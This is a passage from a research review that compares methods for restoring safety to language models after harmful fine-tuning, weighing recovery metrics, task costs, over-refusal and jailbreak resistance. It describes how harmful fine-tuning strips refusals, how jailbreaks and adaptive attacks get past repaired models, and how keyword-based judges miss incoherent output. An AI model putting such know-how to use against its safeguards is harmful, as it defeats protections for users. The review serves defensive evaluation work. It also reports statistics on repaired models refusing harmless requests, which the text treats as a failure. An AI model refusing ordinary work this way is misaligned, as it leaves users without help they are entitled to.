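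Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the models' safety training. After fine-tuning on SST2 with no harmful data, the undefended model scored 52.3 in Huang and colleagues' test and 1.0 in Liu and colleagues'. Both teams started from Llama 2 7B, but Liu and colleagues aligned it on an enriched version of BeaverTails. Huang and colleagues' model was only weakly aligned to begin with, and even mild fine-tuning was enough to undo that. In the other two papers, models that never had safety training scored 78.9 and 79.8 when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, so an undefended score of 79.0 is about the worst this kind of test produces.

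On a well-aligned model, the learning rate and the number of examples could matter much more, so the causes interact. Li and colleagues similarly found in their survey's experiments that a defence's effectiveness depended jointly on the model's architecture and its alignment.

Comparing Vaccine with the undefended model in each test removes some of these differences. Vaccine raised the harmful score by 1.0 and 2.2 points in the first two tests, which could easily be chance, and lowered it by 7.2 in the third. Its developers originally found a drop of 7.0 points. *Safety Anchor* (2026), which evaluates a different defence, gives a drop of 7.3 points on Qwen2.5 7B, from 68.7 to 61.4. The agreement among these three drops of about seven points is partly luck, since at a 20% harmful share the drop was 26.2 points in Liu and colleagues' test and 8.2 in *Safety Anchor*.

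Tiansheng Huang led the work on both Vaccine and Antidote and co-authored *Targeted Vaccine*, so the same researcher contributed to tests in which Vaccine helped and tests in which it didn't. Vaccine's poor result in the Antidote experiments is therefore unlikely to be due to carelessness with a rival's method.

### Safety regained as a share of safety lost

A fairer measure of a repair takes into account how safe the model was before fine-tuning. The recovery fraction divides the safety a repair regains by the safety that fine-tuning removed:

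recovery fraction = (undefended − repaired) / (undefended − aligned),

where each term is a harmful score or an attack success rate. A repair with no effect gets 0%, and one that returns the model to its aligned level gets 100%. A higher figure means that the model ended up safer than it started.

For Antidote on GSM8K, the undefended model scored 77.8 and the repaired one 65.3. Huang and colleagues don't list the aligned model's score, but 52.8, the score after training at the lowest learning rate, is a reasonable substitute. It gives

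(77.8 − 65.3) / (77.8 − 52.8) = 12.5 / 25.0 = 50%,

at a cost of 5.8 points of accuracy. Each score comes from 1,000 test requests, and sampling error alone could move the result by ten points or more in either direction.

One-shot repair did much better on its developers' own tests. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K mixed with 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate from 12.1% to 96.4%. The repair lowered it to 10.0%, a recovery fraction of 86.4/84.3, or 102%. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

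The fraction can change how two methods compare. Panacea also tested Llama 2 7B on GSM8K with a 20% harmful share, and its repaired model scored 34.8, far below Antidote's 65.3. Its undefended model scored 67.0 with the harmful data and 5.2 without it. Measured against 5.2, Panacea regained 52% of the lost safety, almost the same as Antidote. Most of the difference in the final scores existed before either repair. Panacea still had the better result overall, because its accuracy rose by a point while Antidote's fell by almost six.

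A model can have a high recovery fraction and still be unsafe. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples alone, one-shot repair reached a recovery fraction of 110% on Mistral 7B, compared with 102% on both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, yet 16.4% of the harmful requests to Mistral still succeeded. Mistral was the least safe of the three before fine-tuning, when 23.6% of harmful requests succeeded, so it had less safety to regain.

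The fraction also becomes erratic when fine-tuning does little damage. Training Qwen2.5 on GSM8K without harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 12.1% to 14.5%, and the repair lowered it to 9.1%. The fraction is therefore 225%, although the rate fell by only 5.4 points.

### Where the starting score is missing

Yi and colleagues don't report the aligned model's score before fine-tuning, so we can calculate only a minimum for the fraction of lost safety that NLSR recovered. No model can score below zero, so fine-tuning removed at most 56.6 points of safety in the standard SST2 test. NLSR regained 36.2 points, which is at least 64% of the loss. If the aligned model scored 20.4 or more, the true figure is 100% or higher.

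The paper gives two conflicting repaired scores for GSM8K, so the minimum is either 71% (if the score is 15.4) or 53% (if it is 25.1). Either would be a good result, especially as accuracy rose in both cases.

For any repair, the relative drop in the harmful score is a lower limit on the recovery fraction. For Antidote on GSM8K, the relative drop is 16%, while the recovery fraction calculated from an approximate starting score is 50%. Papers that omit the starting score can therefore make a repair of a weakly aligned model look worse than it was.

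This measure doesn't apply to Targeted Vaccine, which changes the model's safety training before the customer fine-tunes it, so there is no damaged model to restore. We can only compare how much fine-tuning damages two separately trained models, one with the method and one without. In Liu and colleagues' SST2 test, changing the customer's data from harmless to 10% harmful raised the undefended model's score by 29.9 points and Targeted Vaccine's by 14.2, so the method prevented 53% of the increase. That is close to Antidote's 50%, but Targeted Vaccine can't repair a model that is already damaged.

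### A direct comparison on Llama 2

Tests of several methods on the same model avoid many of these problems. Zhang and colleagues compared one-shot repair with seven other defences on Llama 2 7B Chat, which they had fine-tuned to write database queries. Four of the seven act during fine-tuning: Lisa, BackdoorAlign, ConstrainedSFT and STAR-DSS. BackdoorAlign adds safety examples that begin with a secret trigger, which the provider later puts in front of users' requests. ConstrainedSFT limits how much the first few words of the model's answers can change. STAR-DSS adjusts the training signal token by token to discourage unsafe answers.

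Vaccine acts before fine-tuning, while Antidote and DirectionAlign act afterwards. DirectionAlign resets some of the fine-tuned weights to their aligned values. The SQL score measures word overlap with the correct query.

| Method | Attack success | SQL score | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.0 | 14.9 | – |
| Undefended | 15.4 | 99.4 | – |
| Vaccine | 14.6 | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | 12.0 | 94.3 | 0.20 |
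| Antidote | 10.8 | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.9 | 91.5 | 0.21 |
| ConstrainedSFT | 3.3 | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| DirectionAlign | 2.1 | 96.8 | 1.33 |
| STAR-DSS | 0.0 | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| One-shot repair | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.02 |

Antidote restored 30% of the lost safety but lowered the task score by 6.9 points. One-shot repair restored all of the lost safety without lowering the task score. STAR-DSS was just as safe and nearly as accurate, so one-shot repair's main advantage over it is speed. Vaccine's small improvement amounts to two or three of the 330 test requests.

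This was a fairly easy test, because the customer's data was apparently harmless. In the same paper, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 18.5% after fine-tuning on the SQL data alone, and 96.7% when the data also contained 100 harmful examples. The table's undefended rate of 15.4% clearly fits the first case. The table therefore doesn't show how the rival methods would compare after harmful fine-tuning, the main problem that most of them address. It also includes only two other repair methods, leaving out NLSR, RESTA and Safe LoRA.

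### Rivals' results and independent tests

Nearly all direct comparisons come from researchers introducing their own method. They know how to tune that method, and may give the others only default settings. For example, Safe LoRA's developers chose its similarity threshold to suit the task, while Yi and colleagues used 0.6 in all their tables. At that setting, Safe LoRA lowered the harmful score on GSM8K only from 53.2 to 45.0, and accuracy fell from 51.0% to 27.2%. A lower threshold alters less of the customer's training, so it might have preserved more accuracy, but it probably wouldn't have made the model safer.

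A method can look better in outside tests than in its developers' own. In Ham and colleagues' comparison, Antidote lowered the harmful score by 48 points when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, a much larger drop than any its developers reported.

A ranking that recurs in several papers deserves more trust than any single score. Models trained with Lisa gave fewer harmful answers than those trained with Vaccine in the Antidote, NLSR, *Safety Anchor* and one-shot comparisons, by 15, 14, 33 and 3 points. Hossain and colleagues, who built a benchmark instead of a defence, found the same ranking when 30% of the data was harmful. But when the data was harmless, Lisa did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in their tests, with attack success rates of up to 39%, compared with 12% to 25% for ordinary LoRA and Vaccine. Few pairs of repair methods seem to have been compared more than once, so their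 ranking usually depends on one team's experiments.

Even an independent test can be unfair to a method. Hossain and colleagues set Vaccine's perturbation size to 0.1, a twentieth of the value Liu and colleagues had used, so the perturbation may have had very little effect. Hossain and colleagues also list Safe LoRA among the defences in their experiments, but their written results discuss only ordinary LoRA, Lisa and Vaccine.

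Hossain and colleagues also found that over 60% of 24 recent defences were originally tested on a combination of datasets that no other method shared. Scoring also varies. Hossain and colleagues calculate attack success rate using a list of refusal keywords that includes "illegal" and "Hello!", whereas the one-shot paper uses a classifier that judges the content of the answer.

Other independent work is more recent. Zhang and colleagues compared six training methods for retraining unsafe models and did not propose a new one. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tests Safe LoRA on 80 combinations of four models, five datasets and four LoRA settings, and measures both accuracy and harmful answers after every epoch. Unlike a single final score, these measurements can show whether a model is safe only because it has learned less of the task. Seth and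 colleagues' library of repair methods should make such tests easier to run.

Repeated runs matter as much as independence. Akram and colleagues trained and tested the same configuration of their defence twice. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the harm rate was 24% in one run and 32% in the other. Afterwards it was 20% in both, but the refusal rate was 20% in the first run and 40% in the second. The test was so small that this gap amounts to only two answers. On the researchers' combined measure of resilience, the two runs scored 72 and 81 and a rival defence scored 82, so the rival looks clearly better than one run but tied with the other. Akram and colleagues sensibly decline to rank the methods.

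*A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes a more serious case, an earlier re-test of RepNoise and TAR, two alternatives to Targeted Vaccine. Repeating the attack with other random seeds, or changing the learning-rate schedule, prompt template or data, overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. Both methods harden a model before fine-tuning, so this doesn't directly discredit any repair method. But most of the repair results also come from a single run under one set of conditions.

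### Why SST2 hides the cost of a repair

The same repair can barely reduce accuracy on one task and greatly reduce it on another. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy without the defence, then with it.

| Method | Tested by | SST2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote | Huang and colleagues | 95.2 → 93.4 | 21.9 → 16.1 |
| LDIFS | Huang and colleagues | 95.2 → 93.2 | 21.9 → 6.1 |
| Safe LoRA | Yi and colleagues | 94.8 → 94.0 | 51.0 → 27.2 |
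| NLSR | Yi and colleagues | 94.8 → 95.2 | 51.0 → 55.6 |
| Targeted Vaccine | Liu and colleagues | 95.0 → 92.4 | 17.6 → 14.0 |

Safe LoRA lost less than one point on SST2 but nearly half its correct answers on GSM8K. LDIFS, which restrains the model during fine-tuning, lost two points on SST2 but almost three-quarters of its correct answers on GSM8K. Judging by SST2 alone, all five methods would seem harmless to the customer's task.

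One reason is that errors add up over the steps of an arithmetic problem. Suppose a repair lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 95%, and that errors are independent. Accuracy on a one-step task such as SST2 falls by three points. On an eight-step problem it falls from 0.98⁸ to 0.95⁸, or from 85% to 66%.

A model also needs very little fine-tuning to do well on SST2. In Huang and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 92.2% after training on 100 examples and 95.2% after 5,000. A repair could therefore erase everything the model learned from the other 4,900 examples and lower accuracy by only three points.

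For this reason it helps to measure how much of the customer's improvement survives:

share of task gain kept = (repaired − aligned) / (undefended − aligned),

this time using task scores. On GSM8K, fine-tuning raised the Antidote model's accuracy from about 4.3% to 21.9%, and the repaired model scored 16.1%. It kept 11.8 of 17.6 points, or 67%. In the one-shot comparison on SQL, Antidote kept 92%. One-shot repair kept 99% of Qwen2.5's gain on the mixed GSM8K data.

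GSM8K is a weaker test of what a repair erases in newer chat models. Llama 3.1 8B already solved 76.7% of the problems before Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it, and 84.9% afterwards. A repair that restored the aligned model would lose only eight points, which could still look like a good result. The SQL task is more revealing for this model, since its score rose from 26.4 to 98.3, but less so for Qwen2.5, which started at 78.3. A good test needs a task that the aligned model does badly, and that task depends on the model.

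### Requirements, costs and results for each method

The next table uses GSM8K results where possible. "Harmful answers" covers harmful scores, attack success rates and, for TRACE and Safe Delta, 100 minus the safety rate. Arrows run from the undefended model's result to the protected model's.

| Method | When it acts | What it changes | Data and extra models | Computation | Harmful answers (%) | Task score | Test conditions |
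|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote | After | Sets selected weights to zero | 2,000 harmful pairs | 2.4 minutes per customer | 77.8 → 65.3 | 21.9 → 16.1 | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K, 20% harmful |
| NLSR | After | Copies selected LoRA values | Safe answers, preference pairs, reference model | 3.3 minutes to find positions, reusable | 53.2 → 15.4 (or 25.1) | 51.0 → 55.6 (or 53.0) | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K, 5% harmful |
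| Targeted Vaccine | Before | Safety training | 2,000 safe and 200 harmful pairs | About 4.3 extra hours, once, with 11,604 safe pairs | 69.7 → 18.0 | 17.6 → 14.0 | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K, 10% harmful |
| Panacea | During and after | Adds a perturbation to the weights | 1,000 harmful pairs | 15 minutes per customer | 45.8 → 20.1 | 16.2 → 16.7 | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K, 10% harmful |
| RESTA | After | Adds a safety vector | 100 harmful pairs, unaligned model | 7 seconds per customer | 18.2 → 5.9 | 26.4 → 26.4 | Llama 2 7B Chat, harmless data; safety averaged over five tasks, accuracy on GSM8K |
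| Safe LoRA | After | Projects part of the weight change | Aligned and base models | 2 minutes per customer | 45.5 → 8.8 | 50.7 → 49.8 | Llama 2 7B Chat, summaries and 100 harmful pairs |
| Safe Delta | After | Removes some weight changes, adds a correction | Aligned model, estimates of safety cost and usefulness | 27 seconds per customer | 88 → 2 | 40 → 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K and 500 harmful pairs |
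| IRR | After | Removes some weight changes, adjusts the rest | Aligned model, estimates of which changes are unsafe | – | – | – | Not in the 2026 re-test |
| One-shot repair | After | Trains for ten more steps | One refusal | About a minute per customer | 96.4 → 10.0 | 80.3 → 80.2 | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K and 100 harmful pairs |
| TRACE | Trained before, added after | Adds a LoRA patch | 5,000 harmful requests with both harmful answers and refusals, 5,000 ordinary pairs | 21 minutes on eight GPUs, once; 0.4 seconds per customer | 88 → 0 | 40 → 40 | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K and 500 harmful pairs |
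| Q-realign | After, during compression | Rounding and clipping of weights | About 1,000 requests for classifiers, 200 for compression | 1.4 hours per customer | 21.5 → 3.5 | 27.3 → 26.6 | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K, 10% harmful |
| HyperSafe | When the model answers | Adds a classifier, leaves the weights alone | Trained hypernetwork, 50 sample requests | Under a minute per customer | 22.4 → 0.1 | 69.3 → 68.5 | Llama 3 8B, average of 12 harmless tasks |

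Only the TRACE and Safe Delta rows describe the same damaged model, so only those two can be compared directly. Even that comparison is partial because it covers one model, and Safe Delta improved Qwen3.5's GSM8K accuracy in the same re-test. The figures for the one-shot method come from its developers, and the method restored refusals much less reliably in that re-test.

The methods' requirements are easier to compare than their results. NLSR needs an earlier checkpoint, which some providers lack, while one-shot repair needs only one example of a refusal and a way to train the model.

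The timings come from different GPUs, and they leave out any testing a provider does to choose a repair's strength for each customer.

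## Over-refusal, general ability and renewed attack after repair

A repaired model with a low harmful score and good task accuracy may still refuse ordinary questions, or have lost skills that the customer's task doesn't use. It may also answer reworded harmful requests, or lose its refusals again the next time it is fine-tuned. Papers on repair rarely test for these problems.

### Refusals, harmless answers and incoherent text

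A model can avoid a harmful answer by refusing, by writing something harmless or by writing nonsense. Seth and colleagues asked two versions of a medical model how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record. The undefended model repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements, while the repaired model refused. Neither gave a harmless answer, which might have explained how to correct a faulty record.

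The two most common kinds of judge score these answers differently:

| Answer to a harmful request | Refusal-keyword check | Harmfulness classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Safe | Safe |
| Harmless answer without a refusal | Unsafe | Safe |
| Incoherent text | Usually unsafe | Safe or unsafe |

Using both judges separates refusals from harmless answers. Neither judge reliably identifies incoherent text, which requires a human reader, a capable language model as judge, or a test of the model's remaining abilities. In another run, Seth and colleagues added a safety vector to the medical model at full strength. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 57.5% to 13.5%, probably because the model was broken rather than more willing to help with harm. Its accuracy on medical exam questions also fell, from 50.6% to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

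Whether a study measures refusals or content can change which defence looks best. Akram and colleagues compared three defences that act before fine-tuning: Vaccine, Booster and a combination of the two. Booster trains a model so that a simulated harmful update has little effect. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 500 harmful examples and sent it ten harmful requests. OpenAI's moderation service scored the content of the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores safer.

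| Defence | Refusals before fine-tuning | Refusals after | Moderation score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |

The combination produced the safest content but the fewest refusals. With only ten requests, the gap between 50% and 20% is three answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it could easily be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that content safety and refusal rate can diverge than that any of these defences is better than the others.

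Akram and colleagues also tried a cruder harm score, which adds ten points for each listed alarming word in an answer. A refusal containing "address", "harmful" and "illegal" scores 30, while dangerous instructions that avoid the listed words score 0. For two of the three defences, this score improved (fell) after harmful fine-tuning, apparently because the models had stopped writing refusals.

### Refusing harmless requests

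XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, contains 250 harmless requests that a good model should answer. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), it pairs harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill a process" on a computer, with unsafe ones. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless requests. According to *DDOR* (2026), its hard subset consists of 1,000 that several strong models refused.

The safety rate measures only responses to harmful requests, so a model can score near 100% and still refuse many harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The repaired model refuses all 10, for a safety rate of 100%, but it also refuses 5% of the 990 harmless requests, or about 50. About five out of six refusals are then of harmless requests. If the undefended model would have answered eight of the harmful requests, the repair prevents eight harmful answers and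 about 50 useful ones.

The most direct evidence on repaired models comes from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. Their repair, SPECTRA, finds a refusal direction r by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, as Han and Takahashi's SDA does. It then changes a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

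W′ = W + αr(rᵀΠW),

where α sets the strength and Π projects the layer's output onto the directions most active on harmful prompts. Without Π, this is SDA's formula, which increased refusals of harmless requests by 4.4 points. The projection should protect harmless requests, whose outputs are supposed to lie mostly outside those directions.

For Llama 2, however, Π kept between half and three-quarters of all directions, so it can't be very selective by itself. The choice of r seems to matter more. In one model, the update was much stronger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones when r came from the aligned model, but only slightly stronger when r came from the fine-tuned model.

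Chhabra and colleagues applied SPECTRA and five other methods to models fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial data. They then gave each model 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether it refused. SPECTRA raised the refusal rate by 0.2 percentage points on average. SafeMERGE, which blends selected layers with those of a safer model, raised it by 15.0 points. ActAdd, which adds a refusal direction to the model's internal state, raised it by 94.0 points, so the models refused almost everything.

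The comparison omits the other methods' safety scores, so some may have refused more harmful requests too. ActAdd's strength was clearly far too high. The test was also fairly easy, because few Alpaca instructions sound dangerous. SPECTRA's own harmless prompts came from Alpaca as well, so XSTest or OR-Bench would be a fairer check.

Seth and colleagues found that, of three repairs tested on their medical model, SafeMERGE best balanced refusing harmful requests with medical accuracy. This comparison didn't measure over-refusal, so it could make a repair look good even if the repaired model refused too many harmless requests. Their library can score OR-Bench's hard harmless requests separately, but their paper gives no results for them.

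The same gap makes some of their best results hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B refused 80.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on mathematics and 77.5% afterwards. Adding a safety vector raised the figure to 96.7%. Seth and colleagues warn that the refusal rate alone can't show whether the model became safer than the original or simply refuses more requests of every kind.

Extra safety training can have the same side effect. After such training in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Zephyr 7B refused 16.0% of XSTest's harmless requests (40), up from 2.8% (seven). Repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning by retraining it on hundreds of safe answers is a similar process, though this experiment was not such a repair.

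Over-refusal scores can also miss failures. *CLEAR* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal only if it opens with a standard phrase such as "I'm sorry", and treats everything else as full compliance. A model that wrote only gibberish would therefore get a perfect over-refusal score, and some harmfulness classifiers might also rate it perfectly safe. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) distinguishes full refusals from partial ones, where the model first declines and then answers, but counts only full refusals in its score.

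Apparently, no one has published XSTest or OR-Bench results for Antidote, NLSR, Targeted Vaccine, Panacea, RESTA, Safe LoRA, Safe Delta, IRR, one-shot repair, TRACE, Q-realign or HyperSafe. HyperSafe's lower accuracy on news articles is indirect evidence of some false refusals. The missing results matter most for TRACE and Safe Delta, whose safety rates are often close to 100%.

### Skills outside the customer's task

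Customers usually expect a fine-tuned model to keep general abilities such as answering questions and following instructions. The MT-Bench and MMLU results described earlier give some evidence on whether Safe LoRA and Q-realign preserve these abilities.

Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on five sets of questions about reading, science and common sense. Most scores changed by two points or less. The largest losses were in a financial version of Gemma 2, which fell from 91.0% to 86.0% on yes-or-no reading questions and from 80.5% to 77.0% on a test of logical inference. This model also had some of the largest safety gains and the largest rise in false refusals, 1.3 points, which suggests that a stronger effect on refusals brings more side effects.

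Tests with short questions may miss damage that appears in longer conversations. On a test of whether a model keeps following earlier instructions, SPECTRA lowered the financial Gemma model's score from 29.4% to 13.0% but raised the medical Gemma model's from 10.1% to 23.5%. The scores were low before repair and changed in no consistent direction, so we can't tell from them whether SPECTRA helps or harms conversation.

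Harmful fine-tuning can reduce a model's general ability, and repair can reduce it further. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B unsafe with LoRA, which lowered its average score on general tests from 76.4 to 67.7. DPO repair then lowered the score to about 56, for a total loss of about a quarter. Comparing the repaired model only with the unsafe, unrepaired one would miss the first drop.

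The main experiments on Antidote, Targeted Vaccine, Panacea, IRR, TRACE and HyperSafe measure accuracy only on the task the customer trained for. NLSR tests general ability on its reference model, which customers never receive, but not on the repaired models.

### Jailbreaks

Most tests of repair use plain harmful requests, but a user can reword a request to get past a refusal. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, the IRR paper, tests both plain and reworded requests. It applies three repairs to Llama 2 7B Chat after full fine-tuning on GSM8K without harmful examples. The jailbreak test combines several automated attacks with human-written templates. The first two columns give safety rates.

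| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100.0 | 83.0 | – |
| Undefended | 80.1 | 35.3 | 43.1 |
| RESTA | 99.3 | 77.0 | 41.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 99.9 | 82.9 | 22.6 |
| IRR | 99.6 | 79.7 | 42.9 |

Fine-tuning on arithmetic lowered the safety rate by 20 points on plain requests and by 48 on jailbreaks. RESTA restored 87% of the lost resistance to jailbreaks and IRR restored 93%, both with little loss of accuracy. A repair that works by restoring the aligned model's behaviour will usually restore its weaknesses too. About a fifth of the repaired models' answers to jailbreaks were still unsafe, only slightly more than with the aligned model.

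Safe LoRA seems to have done best on jailbreaks only because it undid the fine-tuning. Its accuracy of 22.6% nearly matches the 22.7% that Bhardwaj and colleagues found for the aligned model. The IRR paper also lists identical safety and accuracy figures for Safe LoRA after fine-tuning on Chinese instructions, which looks like a copying error.

IRR had a clearer advantage over RESTA on code. Both made the model much safer against jailbreaks, but IRR kept accuracy at the undefended model's 19.0%, while RESTA reduced it to 14.9%.

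An adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to a particular model or defence, is a harder test than a fixed list of jailbreaks. Chhabra and colleagues separately ran one on the models repaired with SPECTRA. Its success rate fell from 36% to 0% and from 66% to 1% on two Gemma 2 models, but only from 66% to 43% and from 62% to 47% on the legal and financial versions of Llama 2. Their claim that the improvement is independent of the attack method is too strong, because two other attacks on the financial Llama 2 model succeeded exactly as often after the repair as before it.

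The survey by Li and colleagues similarly found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stops attacks at another. The main safety results for Antidote, NLSR, Targeted Vaccine, Panacea, Safe Delta, one-shot repair, TRACE, Q-realign and HyperSafe come from tests with plain harmful requests, so they give little basis for predicting how a repaired model would respond to jailbreaks.

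### A second round of fine-tuning

A customer may fine-tune a repaired model again, either to update it or to remove its refusals. The only direct test of this seems to be the experiment with repeated rounds of ORPO training, in which each repair tended to work slightly less well than the last. No published study of the repair methods named above appears to compare how easily the repaired and original aligned models lose their refusals. Seth and colleagues also list stability under repeated fine-tuning as an open question.

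A related experiment gives some reason for concern. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) made Llama 3 8B models safer by training them against probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Fine-tuning these models on 400 harmless conversations then raised the harmfulness of one model's answers from 0.09 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another's from 0.08 to 0.91. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct scored only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

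Two models can be about equally safe when tested but differ greatly in how well that safety lasts. The original model's developer probably gave it much more varied safety training, which a brief repair may not replace. If repaired models are fragile, a customer could accidentally remove their refusals with an ordinary update. Repairs that return weights to their aligned values, as IRR does, might last longer than repairs that train in new refusals, but this needs testing.
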